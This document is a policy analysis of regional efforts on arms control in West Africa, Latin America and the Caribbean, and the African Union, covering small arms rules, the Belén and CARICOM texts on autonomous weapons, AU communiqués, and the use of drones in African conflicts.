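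Britain went furthest towards enforcing the rule. In its guidance for exporters, *Embargoes and sanctions on West African States*, the government states that it will not license small arms for an ECOWAS country unless the Commission has granted an exemption. The exporter must attach the Commission's confirmation to the application. Britain made this part of its own licensing procedure without signing an agreement with ECOWAS, so the Commission can stop a British sale by refusing an exemption.

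This is the clearest example in either region of a local rule changing what an outside power does, and it cost Britain little. By Wezeman's count, Central and West Africa together bought less than half a per cent of the world's major weapons between 2004 and 2008, and the region's small arms market is unlikely to matter much more to British industry. Germany and the European Union have also paid for parts of the system, including a 5.56 million euro project between 2015 and 2017, according to the UN Development Programme.

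Liberia still obtained weapons from Yugoslavia, and possibly from China and Iran, while under a UN embargo that bound every country. False end-user certificates may have deceived some sellers, but a dealer willing to break a UN embargo had no reason to respect a regional rule that did not bind the seller's government. The system therefore works mainly with exporters that already have strict licensing. Drones would raise the same problem, because West African armies buy them from several countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

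### The departure of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, left ECOWAS on 29 January 2025. They had been among the first nine states to ratify its small arms convention. Together they cover more than half the land area of the old 15-member bloc and border seven of the 12 remaining members. The region's worst insurgencies are centred there.

It is unclear whether the convention still binds the three countries that left ECOWAS. The convention is a separate treaty, and Article 32 requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. None of the three is publicly known to have given such notice, which suggests they remain bound. However, the convention places its duties on "Member States" of ECOWAS, which suggests they are not. The second reading is closer to how the system works, because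 the three countries have no seat in the bodies that decide on exemptions.

The coastal states' duties have not changed. All three departed countries are landlocked, so weapons that reach them by sea have to pass through a port in a neighbouring country. The ban covers transit, so the port state needs an exemption. Article 4 allows one for a member's own defence needs or for peace operations, and arms for Mali's army qualify on neither ground. Read strictly, the convention would stop Togo or Senegal from letting such a shipment through. Deliveries by air from the north avoid the transit ban.

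The three countries still have some obligations under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a global agreement that sets conditions for arms exports and requires members to regulate imports. ECOWAS (2024) published a guide to combining that treaty with the convention in national law. But the treaty does not require a government to ask its neighbours before it buys arms. National commissions can also continue after a country leaves, and Burkina Faso was preparing a new small arms strategy for 2025 to 2029 as it left.

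The Treaty of Tlatelolco has avoided this weakness because it does not depend on the OAS. Nicaragua left the OAS in 2023 but remains a full member of the nuclear-weapon-free zone.

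## Latin American and Caribbean states and autonomous weapons

Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948, hosted the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons in February 2023, at La Ribera de Belén near San José. Delegates from 29 Latin American and Caribbean countries took part, and the United States, Russia and 11 other countries sent observers. The delegates adopted the Belén Communiqué, the first regional text on the subject.

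### What the Belén Communiqué commits states to

The states behind the communiqué pledged to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would set both bans and limits on autonomy in weapons. They called meaningful human control "paramount" to keep war from becoming more dehumanized and to hold individuals and states responsible. They also agreed that existing law was not enough and that governments had to develop it further.

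The communiqué does not define an autonomous weapon, list which weapons the treaty should ban, or say where and by when governments should negotiate it. Nor does it require governments to refrain from buying or using autonomous weapons in the meantime. Article 36, a British campaign group, conceded in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that the text offered no roadmap, but valued it for making it normal to work on the issue outside the CCW and for including Caribbean states that do not take part there.

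Campaigners usually count 33 states behind the communiqué, which would be every independent country in the region. But the attendance list in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by two Human Rights Watch staff who campaign for a treaty, puts the number at "over 30". The difference leaves Nicaragua's support in doubt, and Nicaragua later abstained at the UN. It has no legal importance, since no state had to sign or ratify the communiqué.

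Eight days before the communiqué, the United States had proposed a political declaration on military AI, and a conference in The Hague had ended with a Dutch "call to action". Both allowed for states to continue developing autonomous weapons within existing law. Of the three groups, only the Latin American and Caribbean governments asked for new law.

### How other bodies took up the text

A month later the leaders of the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain, Portugal and Andorra, met in Santo Domingo. The Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) endorsed the Belén position, giving it the backing of presidents and prime ministers. The wording is very close, but the request is slightly weaker, because the leaders asked for "the negotiation" of a treaty where the Belén delegates had asked for its "urgent negotiation".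 The leaders also added the responsibility of non-state armed groups and the rights of victims.

The OAS General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in June 2023, in one section of a long resolution on international law. It took note of the Belén conference, stressed the need for meaningful human control, and asked two OAS committees to hold a joint meeting on the subject within a year, but it did not call for a treaty.

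Even so, the United States attached a footnote rejecting the whole section. It argued that the CCW was the right forum and that meaningful human control was not a standard in existing law. It also objected to the mention of a draft protocol that a group of states had presented in Geneva in 2022. The resolution still passed, whereas in the CCW the same objection would have removed the disputed words.

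In *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2023), Sophie Orr, the Red Cross director for the Americas, also presents a communiqué by the Central American Integration System (SICA) and a resolution by the Central American Parliament as part of the same regional movement. The Parliament's role is mostly advisory.

### The CARICOM Declaration

Caribbean governments adopted the most specific text. Their declaration came out of a conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023, hosted by CARICOM's agency for crime and security. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes its main commitment, to work towards a global treaty with three parts:

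- a ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control;
- a ban on weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons";
- regulation of all other autonomous weapons.

This is close to what the ICRC proposes. The day before, an ICRC delegate had urged the conference to adopt a strong text. The phrase "or employed" would also cover a weapon built to hit vehicles that an army then used against people.

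The declaration's own contribution concerns crime. In its account of the conference, CARICOM (2023) complains that wars and humanitarian law have dominated the global talks. Caribbean governments worry more about gangs obtaining autonomous weapons, and about the weapons' use in policing and at borders. The Geneva talks leave a gap here because the CCW governs weapons in armed conflict, so a protocol to it would not obviously apply to a police force that sent an autonomous drone after a suspect. A regional treaty could close that gap by covering every use of force by the state.

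Caribbean officials discussed going further on their own. Sir Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador in Washington, told the conference that the region should seriously consider a ban now, and published the argument as *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons* (Sanders, 2023). *Caribbean moving against killer robots* (InDepthNews, 2023) reported that Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, planned to ask the cabinet for national legislation. Neither proposal is publicly known to have led to a law.

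The declaration is not binding, because it came from a conference that a CARICOM agency organized rather than from the heads of government. Like the Belén delegates, the Caribbean governments committed to seeking a global treaty but took on no obligations to one another.

### Since 2023

The region has adopted no comparable text that is publicly known since the CARICOM Declaration. Its governments have worked mainly through the UN and the CCW instead. Of the 31 states that sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, 12 came from Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the list in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). They included Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela, which disagree on many other issues. Automated Decision Research reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on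 the basis of the experts' draft. In 2026 Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined the seven-state proposal for a protocol.

Campaigners have achieved less in the OAS. The Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC took an exhibition on autonomous weapons to events around the 2024 General Assembly in Asunción. The clearest political result reported in TEDIC's *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization* is that one Paraguayan deputy signed the campaign's pledge.

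These governments reasonably prefer global talks because they want rules for the countries that build the weapons, and none of those countries would have to join a regional treaty. Some diplomats may also fear that a regional project would draw support away from the global one. But this reasoning became weaker in November 2026, when the CCW put off any decision on a binding protocol until at least 2028.

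### Argentina and Nicaragua

Argentina helped write the 2022 draft protocol that the United States objected to in the OAS. It also voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Javier Milei had become president twelve days earlier. He has since moved Argentina's foreign policy close to that of the United States and Israel, and Argentina's vote on autonomous weapons has changed accordingly.

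The results below (votes for, votes against and abstentions) come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution, December 2025 | Result | Argentina | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118–9–44 | Against | Against |

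Argentina was the only country in the region to vote against the third resolution, which demanded human control over the command of nuclear weapons. On the same day it joined Israel and the United States in opposing a resolution for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, although it has belonged to Latin America's zone since 1994. On autonomous weapons it has abstained, which stops short of the American position and leaves open the possibility of later support. But Argentina is unlikely to sign a treaty if it will not vote for a recommendation.

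Nicaragua also abstained on the first two resolutions. It usually votes with Russia, so its reasons probably differ from Argentina's. No other country in the region abstained or voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons. Committee votes for the annual resolution rose from 156 in 2025 to 163 in 2026, but the totals do not show whether Argentina or Nicaragua changed its vote.

Most of the region's own organizations look for consensus, so two dissenters out of 33 matter much more there than they would in a vote. Elections since late 2025 have also brought governments friendlier to Washington to power in Bolivia, Chile and Honduras. None of the three countries had opposed a treaty before, but their positions could change.

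### Which body could host a treaty

The OAS has the most experience. It produced the 1997 firearms convention, and it has lawyers, committees and a place to deposit ratifications. Although it usually works by consensus, its charter allows the General Assembly to decide most questions by an absolute majority, so the United States has no formal veto. The 2023 resolution passed despite American opposition.

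US funding and pressure make it hard for the Organization of American States (OAS) to lead on autonomous weapons. The United States pays about half of the OAS regular budget, and in June 2025 a senior American official told its General Assembly that Washington was reviewing its membership. Few governments would want to risk the organization over autonomous weapons. The OAS also no longer covers the whole region, because Nicaragua has left and Cuba has not taken part for decades.

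The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) includes all 33 countries in the region and excludes the United States, which makes it the obvious political forum for a regional initiative on autonomous weapons. But it is more a series of summits than an organization, with no permanent secretariat or founding treaty and a presidency that rotates each year. It works by consensus, which has become hard to reach. At the April 2025 summit in Tegucigalpa, Argentina, Nicaragua and Paraguay objected to the final declaration. Honduras, which held the presidency, announced that there was "sufficient consensus" and issued it anyway. Overriding objections may be acceptable for a declaration, but it is a poor way to begin a treaty that governments must later ratify.

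CARICOM could act fastest, because its heads of government can make a binding decision despite abstentions if three-quarters of the members vote in favour. Several members have no army, and none has a sizeable arms industry. Its members already agreed on what to ban in their 2023 declaration. A few members present difficulties. Guyana faces a Venezuelan claim to about two-thirds of its territory and may not want to give up a cheap means of defence. Montserrat is a British territory and would need the UK's consent. Trinidad and Tobago has broken with its neighbours over the American use of force. Even a unanimous ban would cover only 15 small members, none of which is likely to build such a weapon.

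Central America has a useful precedent in its 1995 framework treaty on security, whose signatories agreed not to acquire weapons of mass destruction or allow them on their territory. A protocol to that treaty could extend the commitment to autonomous weapons. Two of SICA's eight members, Costa Rica and Panama, have no armed forces that might oppose it.

SICA itself is in poor shape, however. Its secretary general, a Nicaraguan, resigned in late 2023, and the post stayed empty for more than a year because the other members would not accept Nicaragua's candidates. Presidencia de El Salvador (2026) describes the dispute as a political crisis that led to Nicaragua's temporary exit in 2024. The other governments have worked around the dispute. According to UNLIREC's *Adoption of the Central America and Dominican Republic Roadmap*, seven countries adopted a plan against firearms trafficking through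 2035, without Nicaragua. SICA, the OAS and a UN disarmament centre supported the plan, and the European Union funded it. The plan is not a treaty, but the same seven countries could negotiate one.

OPANAL, the agency for the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone, has the right membership and decides by vote, but its mandate covers only nuclear weapons. Amending the Treaty of Tlatelolco to widen that mandate would be unwise, because the amendment would need ratifying and would give the nuclear-weapon states an opening to reconsider protocols that took 25 years to be fully ratified. OPANAL could more safely lend its secretariat and meeting rooms to a separate treaty.

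The best option is probably a new commission set up solely to draft a treaty, rather than an existing organization. A conference like the one at Belén could create it, as Mexico and its partners did for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and the new treaty could copy Tlatelolco's waiver clause. Argentina, Nicaragua and the United States would have no veto.

However, a state that hosts treaty negotiations does not always ratify the treaty. In 2018 Costa Rica hosted the final negotiations on the Escazú Agreement, a regional treaty on environmental rights. Its congress shelved ratification in early 2023, just before the Belén conference.

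### The region's drones and what a ban would cost

Most of the region's military drones are used only for surveillance. Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico use Israeli-designed aircraft for this, and a person controls them. The few armed types are also remotely piloted, or at least need an operator to choose the target.

Venezuela went furthest in acquiring armed drones. It built drones from Iranian designs, displayed an armed version, the ANSU-100, in 2022, and also obtained the Iranian Mohajer-6, which can carry guided bombs. Argentina ordered Hero loitering munitions from the Israeli company UVision in 2022. An operator watches the target through the Hero's camera and can call off the attack, so it falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. In Brazil, the drone maker XMobots has worked with the European company MBDA on fitting a missile to its Nauru 1000C. Colombia is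 developing its own attack drones.

A ban would therefore require the region's armed forces to give up almost nothing that they now have, with two possible exceptions that depend on the treaty's wording. Some warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew would react too slowly. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru also own anti-ship missiles that switch on their radar near the end of the flight and home in on a ship. The crew has usually chosen that ship before launch, but in crowded waters the missile may home in on a different one. A loosely worded ban on weapons that select their own targets could cover both the guns and the missiles. The CARICOM formula would only regulate them, as long as a ship counts as an object and not as a group of people.

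The future burden on the region's states is larger and harder to estimate, because armed groups are pushing the region's armies towards more automation. Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from commercial drones for years, and the Mexican army counted about 260 such attacks in the first eight months of 2023, compared with a handful in 2020. In Colombia, guerrilla factions began using drones widely in 2024. In August 2025 a drone attack brought down a police helicopter in Antioquia and killed at least 12 officers. That October, a gang in Rio de Janeiro used drones to drop explosives on police during a raid.

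Soldiers usually respond by jamming the drones, so attackers are likely to turn next to fibre-optic cables or software that recognizes targets. A treaty will not stop gangs that get such software, and the armies bound by it will ask why they should do without. A ban on weapons that target people would still let those armies build automatic defences against drones, but it would stop them from sending autonomous drones after gunmen. The Colombian and Mexican armies might one day want to do that, but mistakes would be most likely in such attacks, since a gunman without a uniform looks like any other man carrying a tool on his shoulder.

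Gangs control most of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, and since March 2025 a government task force, helped by foreign contractors, has attacked them with small explosive drones. The strikes have killed hundreds of people, including at least eight children in a single strike in Cité Soleil in September 2025. Haiti belongs to CARICOM and sent delegates to Belén, but neither the CARICOM text nor the Belén text would prohibit these strikes, because people fly the drones. Haitian officials can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up anything they now do. But a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not restrict the deadliest use of drones in the region.

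### CELAC's zone of peace

In January 2014, CELAC's leaders met in Havana and proclaimed Latin America and the Caribbean a "Zone of Peace". They promised to settle disputes peacefully, in order to permanently end the threat or use of force in the region, and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. They also urged the rest of the world to respect the proclamation. CELAC's *Special Declaration on Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) adds that the proclamation commits CELAC's leaders to promote nuclear disarmament as a priority. The proclamation contains no specific rule on conventional weapons, but the Ibero-American leaders cited it in their communiqué on autonomous weapons. A regional treaty on these weapons would almost certainly cite it too.

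The proclamation is a political statement, with no inspections, complaints procedure or protocol for outside states. It has been of some use between members. In December 2023, after Venezuela held a referendum on annexing the Essequibo region of Guyana, the leaders of CELAC and CARICOM brought the two presidents together in Saint Vincent, where both promised not to use force. Venezuela has kept its claim but has not invaded.

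The American campaign that began in 2025 was a much harder test. The United States sent warships to the southern Caribbean that August, and on 2 September it began attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs. By the end of the year it had killed more than 100 people in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to stand trial.

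CELAC could not agree on a response at any stage. In September 2025 about 20 of its members backed a statement of concern over the military deployment, but Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay and others did not. CARICOM's leaders reaffirmed the zone of peace in October, but Trinidad and Tobago reserved its position. Its prime minister, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, had publicly supported the strikes, and the country hosted an American destroyer later that month. CELAC's foreign ministers met the day after Maduro's capture but issued no joint statement. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay condemned the operation together with Spain, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, celebrated it.

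There is no sign that the proclamation affected any American decision. This is unsurprising, since the United States had never accepted it, and the UN Charter, which it has accepted, already forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. The split among members is more worrying for a regional treaty. Several governments welcomed an attack on a fellow member or stayed silent, so a treaty could not count on all of its parties to object if an outside power broke its terms.

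CELAC's leaders have nevertheless kept the proclamation. At their 2023 summit, they stressed its "full validity" in the *Buenos Aires Declaration*, and a draft for the 2024 summit used the same phrase. At the tenth summit, in 2026, CELAC repeated the phrase and added an unreserved commitment by members to ensure that all states respect the proclamation, but did not explain how they would do this.

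People selected the targets of the boat strikes, and there is no public evidence that autonomous weapons were used in the raid on Caracas. But in January 2025 the US Navy announced that it would send robotic and autonomous vessels and aircraft to the region under the name Operation Southern Spear, at first to track smugglers. The Pentagon later used that name for the wider campaign. The vessels do surveillance and are not known to carry weapons. They operate mostly on the high seas, where a regional treaty would not apply to them.

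## African states and autonomous weapons

West African governments adopted the next regional text after the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration. Representatives of the ECOWAS states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 17 and 18 April 2024 and issued a communiqué that cites both. The African Union, whose 55 members cover the whole continent, began work on its own position two months later and had not finished it by November 2026.

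### The Freetown Communiqué

ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024) contains four commitments. The delegates promised to support the "urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" with specific prohibitions and regulations, in line with humanitarian law, human rights law and ethical principles. They also promised to cooperate on common positions and to work with international organizations, campaigners and researchers. Finally, they endorsed "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position". West African states had therefore not yet agreed on a common position, and the communiqué did not commit them to leading the treaty negotiations.

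The delegates did not say which weapons the treaty should ban, although Caribbean governments had named two categories seven months earlier. They mentioned meaningful human control only in the preamble, where they called it critical for meeting ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations. The text contains no request that governments hold off buying autonomous weapons in the meantime.

The preamble's main addition is the delegates' fear that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. They linked this to the region's past conflicts, which weak international controls on arms trafficking had made worse.

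ECOWAS already had a legal tool for that problem, a small arms convention that requires members to get their neighbours' agreement before importing weapons. In a speech apparently given at the Freetown conference, an African Union representative suggested adding lethal autonomous weapons to the convention. The delegates did not take up the idea. It would have meant amending the convention, and members would have had to ask their neighbours' permission for a type of weapon that several of them might soon want. It also would not have covered Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which all had Turkish armed drones and had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc.

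The communiqué is not legally binding, because it came from delegates at a conference. The ECOWAS heads of state could turn it into a binding supplementary act, but there is no public record that they have tried.

### Four communiqués from the Peace and Security Council

The African Union's Peace and Security Council has a stronger legal position, since its decisions bind all AU members. Four of its communiqués since 2024 relate to autonomous weapons.

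| Communiqué | Autonomous weapons | Human control | Common African position | Charter on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1214, June 2024 | Not named | Not named | Two requested | Not named |
| 1267, March 2025 | Concern about armed groups misusing military AI | None reported | Request repeated | Draft requested |
| 1307, October 2025 | Members should regulate them | Not named | Faster work on the one about humanitarian law | Not named |
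| 1339, April 2026 | Not named | A principle for future AI rules | Faster work on the one about peace and security | "Frameworks/charter" |

A common African position lets the continent's diplomats take the same stance in global talks. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, the African Union Peace and Security Council requested two common positions on AI. It asked the special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace, a legal expert, to write one on the humanitarian law that governs AI in armed conflict. It asked the AU Commission, the organization's secretariat, to write the other, on what AI means for peace, security, democracy and development. The council also wanted rules for the use of AI in military operations and a report every six months on options for governing AI. The AU had reason to think it could agree on these positions, because in January 2024 the council had adopted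 one on how international law applies in cyberspace.

In March 2025 foreign ministers took over the subject at a video meeting. Only eight of the council's 15 members took part, according to Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose minister chaired the meeting. Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025), from a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the council, reports that the ministers asked the AU Commission to draft an African charter on AI, with a section on its peaceful use. Amani Africa's account does not make clear whether the charter would be a treaty that governments ratify, like the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, or a political text. The group also found that the ministers' communiqué did not mention the rules for military AI that the council had requested nine months earlier, or the six-monthly reports.

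At the same meeting, the head of the AU Commission did raise the issue, warning that unchecked AI would amplify existing threats through disinformation, cyberattacks "and even autonomous weapons" (Youssouf, 2025, *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*).

The African Union Peace and Security Council has referred directly to autonomous weapons only once, in October 2025, after a Red Cross briefing on Africa's humanitarian situation. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1307 (2025)*, members stressed the importance of regulating "autonomous weapons such as drones and artificial intelligence". The phrase is unfortunate because pilots control most of the armed drones in Africa's wars, which puts those drones outside every definition under discussion in Geneva. If the common position repeated the phrase, African diplomats would have to explain whether they wanted to regulate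 all armed drones, which many of their governments own, or only those that select targets without human control.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* contains the strongest statement of principle. In one of its 20 paragraphs, ministers called for AI "frameworks/charter" that would follow humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control". In another, they expressed concern about the "potential weaponization of AI" but also asked for more electricity, computing power, data and expertise in Africa. Much of the rest concerns Africa's AI industry, including an African fund for AI, a centre of excellence, and the transfer of technology and source code from abroad. The first paragraph reaffirms Africa's "sovereign right to harness artificial intelligence for peace, security, and development".

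Capacity and restraint can support each other, since an army has little control over imported targeting software if nobody in the country can examine it. But a defence ministry would also justify buying autonomous weapons by citing a sovereign right to use AI for security, and the ministers did not say where that right ends. The ministers welcomed the continent's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, but did not repeat its warning that autonomous weapons could make conflicts worse.

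In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcome the April text as more sober than the council's earlier ones, but say the council could focus more on lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous drones and targeting by algorithm. They also warn that AU bodies are making separate AI policies that may not fit together.

The charter, the study that should support it, and both common positions were still unfinished in April 2026. The ministers asked the AU Commission to "expedite" the study and one of the positions, and replaced the six-monthly reports with "periodic" ones. In November an analyst at the Institute for Security Studies was still urging the AU to agree on a common negotiating stance.

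African diplomats in Geneva have taken a clearer position than their ministers. In 2018 the African Group told the CCW's experts that it was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" for people to give up control to machines. In 2021 the group called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, as the Freetown delegates recalled. The group has not changed its stance, so Africa already has a negotiating position in practice. A formal AU text would add the authority of heads of state and could supply the definition that neither the Freetown delegates nor the council has attempted.

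### Machine autonomy and the right to life

Africa's oldest official text on autonomous weapons is the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), published eight years before the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. It sets out how the Commission interprets Article 4 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which protects the right to life. The Charter, a 1981 treaty, binds every AU member except Morocco. The Commission, which monitors the treaty, is separate from the AU's secretariat.

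Under paragraph 35 of the comment, which Just Security quotes, any machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". The right to life applies in peace as well as war, so this standard also covers police forces and border guards, whom a CCW protocol might miss. According to Just Security, the comment also gives states some duties towards people outside their territory. The article's writer wondered what this meant for African governments that host American drone bases. A host that knew about unlawful strikes from its territory might be breaching its own duty, even though the United States has no obligations under the African Charter.

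The African Commission's library files the comment among "soft law instruments", texts that guide states without binding them. IHRDA, a human rights law organization in The Gambia, notes that it "does not put in place new standards". Sang (2021), in *International humanitarian law in the African Commission's General Comment No 3*, calls it "authoritative normative guidance" for armed conflict. These descriptions are compatible because Article 4 is the binding rule, and the comment shows how the Commission, which hears complaints under the treaty, is likely to apply it.

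A family whose relative died in an autonomous strike could therefore argue that the government responsible had violated Article 4 by leaving the decision to a machine. But the African Commission's decisions on complaints are only recommendations. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can give binding judgments, though only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and most of those do not let individuals sue them directly. There is no public record of a complaint about an autonomous weapon.

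The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has itself treated human control as a rule yet to be established. Its *ACHPR/Res. 473 (EXT.OS/ XXXI) 2021* described human control over AI as an "emerging norm" that states should codify "as a human rights principle", and urged the AU to write a regional framework. *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), which the Commission requested, argues that autonomous weapons may be unable to tell civilians from fighters or to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because both tasks take human judgement. If such a weapon kills unlawfully, it may be hard to hold any person responsible. Amnesty International's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* describes the study as a draft open for comment, so it has even less weight than the general comment.

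In 2025 the UN Secretary-General asked for views on military AI, and Solomon Ayele Dersso replied for the African Commission in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025). Dersso, a commissioner, also founded Amani Africa and is the lead author of its 2026 article, so the two criticisms of AU policy are not independent. He bases his case in the submission on Article 23 of the African Charter, which gives peoples a right to peace and security. He argues that this right obliges governments to judge military AI by the harm it may do to people as well as by its effect on relations between states.

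Two of the submission's points go beyond the usual debate in Geneva. It asks for openness about the transfer of military AI between countries, as well as its development. It also argues that rules should cover the mining of cobalt, lithium and rare earths for military AI, because competition for African minerals feeds wars. However, it asks for regulation under existing human rights and humanitarian law rather than a ban on any autonomous weapon, and it mentions human control only briefly at the end. As one contribution to a UN report, it creates no legal duty.

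### Drones in Africa's wars

The African Commission's texts concern weapons that may choose their own targets, but the weapons now killing African civilians mostly have human operators. Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been fighting for control of the country since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones there between January and October 2026, or more than five a day, according to an Institute for Security Studies analysis carried by allAfrica. The analysis also cites a strike that killed at least 57 civilians in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in 2022, and strikes that killed 23 civilians, 14 of them children, in Somalia in 2024.

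Rahel Hassen, who wrote the analysis, points out that these cases do not establish that the drones selected their targets autonomously. Pilots guide many such drones by video link, and others fly to coordinates entered before launch. Neither kind fits the CCW experts' working description of autonomous weapons. An attack on a market may be a deliberate or careless crime even if no software chose the target. The treaty the Freetown delegates wanted would probably not have forbidden most of these strikes, although existing humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians.

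The best-known possible use of autonomous weapons in Africa was in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that any of them had chosen a target on its own or killed anyone in that mode. STM said that an operator had to order each attack. A commentary carried by allAfrica notes doubts about whether the Kargu can tell soldiers from civilians.

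Most of the armed drones used in Africa come from outside the continent. Turkey has sold them to governments including Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Togo and Somalia. Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco have bought Chinese models. Sudan's army has flown Iranian and Turkish drones, and the Rapid Support Forces have used Chinese-made ones. In January 2024, UN experts described allegations that the United Arab Emirates had supplied the Rapid Support Forces as credible, but the Emirates denies them. Most of the main suppliers are not among the governments blocking a treaty in Geneva, so a rule that changed only American and Russian policy would leave much of this trade unaffected.

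According to allAfrica, US Africa Command tested the Triton, an uncrewed vessel that can gather intelligence by itself, with West African navies during an anti-piracy exercise in Gabon in May 2024. Such exercises give African officers their first experience of autonomous equipment, on terms set by the country that makes it.

African companies also make drones. South Africa's industry is the most advanced. Milkor makes a large drone that can carry weapons, and in 2021 Paramount presented the N-Raven, a loitering munition designed to attack in swarms. Ethiopia opened a drone factory in 2025, and Egypt, Nigeria and Morocco make their own drones, in some cases with foreign partners. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, an academic article, finds that African countries are already producing, buying, testing and operating weapons with autonomous features.

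That article also argues that autonomous weapons could improve surveillance and precision, reduce military casualties and lower the cost of operations for governments facing insurgencies. Because the weapons could also harm human rights, democracy and regional stability, it recommends weighing the risks against the benefits rather than imposing a general ban. The Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* also reports supporters' claim that machines feel no hatred or fatigue, so using them might reduce the rape, looting and burning of farms that often come with war.

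Most of the benefits in this list come from drones and do not require software to choose the target. A remotely piloted drone can already keep soldiers out of danger and watch a road for hours. Autonomy adds resistance to jamming and lets one operator run more aircraft, which matters most against an enemy with modern electronics. Few African insurgents have had such equipment, though they are acquiring drones themselves. Dersso's submission mentions that the Islamic State's West African branch has armed drones. The claim about hatred is also weak, because a commander who wants to destroy a village can order machines to do it.

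### The lesson of cluster munitions

Hassen compares autonomous weapons with cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs fail to explode and lie in fields for years until a farmer or a child sets them off. Foreign factories made most of the cluster munitions used in Africa, and African civilians have suffered the lasting harm. Hassen expects a similar pattern with autonomous weapons, with other countries designing and testing the software and African towns suffering from its errors.

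The comparison is strongest on incentives. A manufacturer loses little if its product fails in a distant war, and the buyer often cannot tell how the product will behave. The buyer of an autonomous weapon knows even less, because a software update can change how the weapon selects targets without any visible change to it. Hassen therefore wants African governments to require suppliers to disclose how a weapon selects targets and hand over test results before a purchase, and wants armies to reassess the weapon after each software update. A government can adopt these rules without waiting for the talks in Geneva, although sellers may refuse a small customer's demands.

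The comparison is weaker for the kind of harm the weapons cause. An unexploded bomblet stays dangerous for decades, while an autonomous drone that misses its target usually does its damage at once. The longer-term danger is that the weapons, or their software, spread to armed groups, as the Freetown delegates feared. Several African governments are themselves buying drones and have used them with heavy civilian losses, so the officials who decide to buy them are not the people harmed.

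Cluster munitions also offer a more hopeful precedent, which supports Hassen's case. Thirty-nine African states met in Livingstone, Zambia, in the spring of 2008 and called for a total ban on the weapons. Two months later, they entered the final negotiations in Dublin as a bloc and resisted efforts to weaken the text. The resulting convention took effect in 2010. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but African governments helped secure a strong treaty by agreeing beforehand on what they wanted. The African Group could do the same for autonomous weapons, but no equivalent negotiation has begun.

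### Voting differences

Most African states voted for the October 2026 resolution that asked the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. Burundi's abstention brought it closer to the majority, since it had voted against the Assembly's resolution in December 2025. Hassen takes the two abstentions as a sign that the African position may be less widely shared than the AU hopes.

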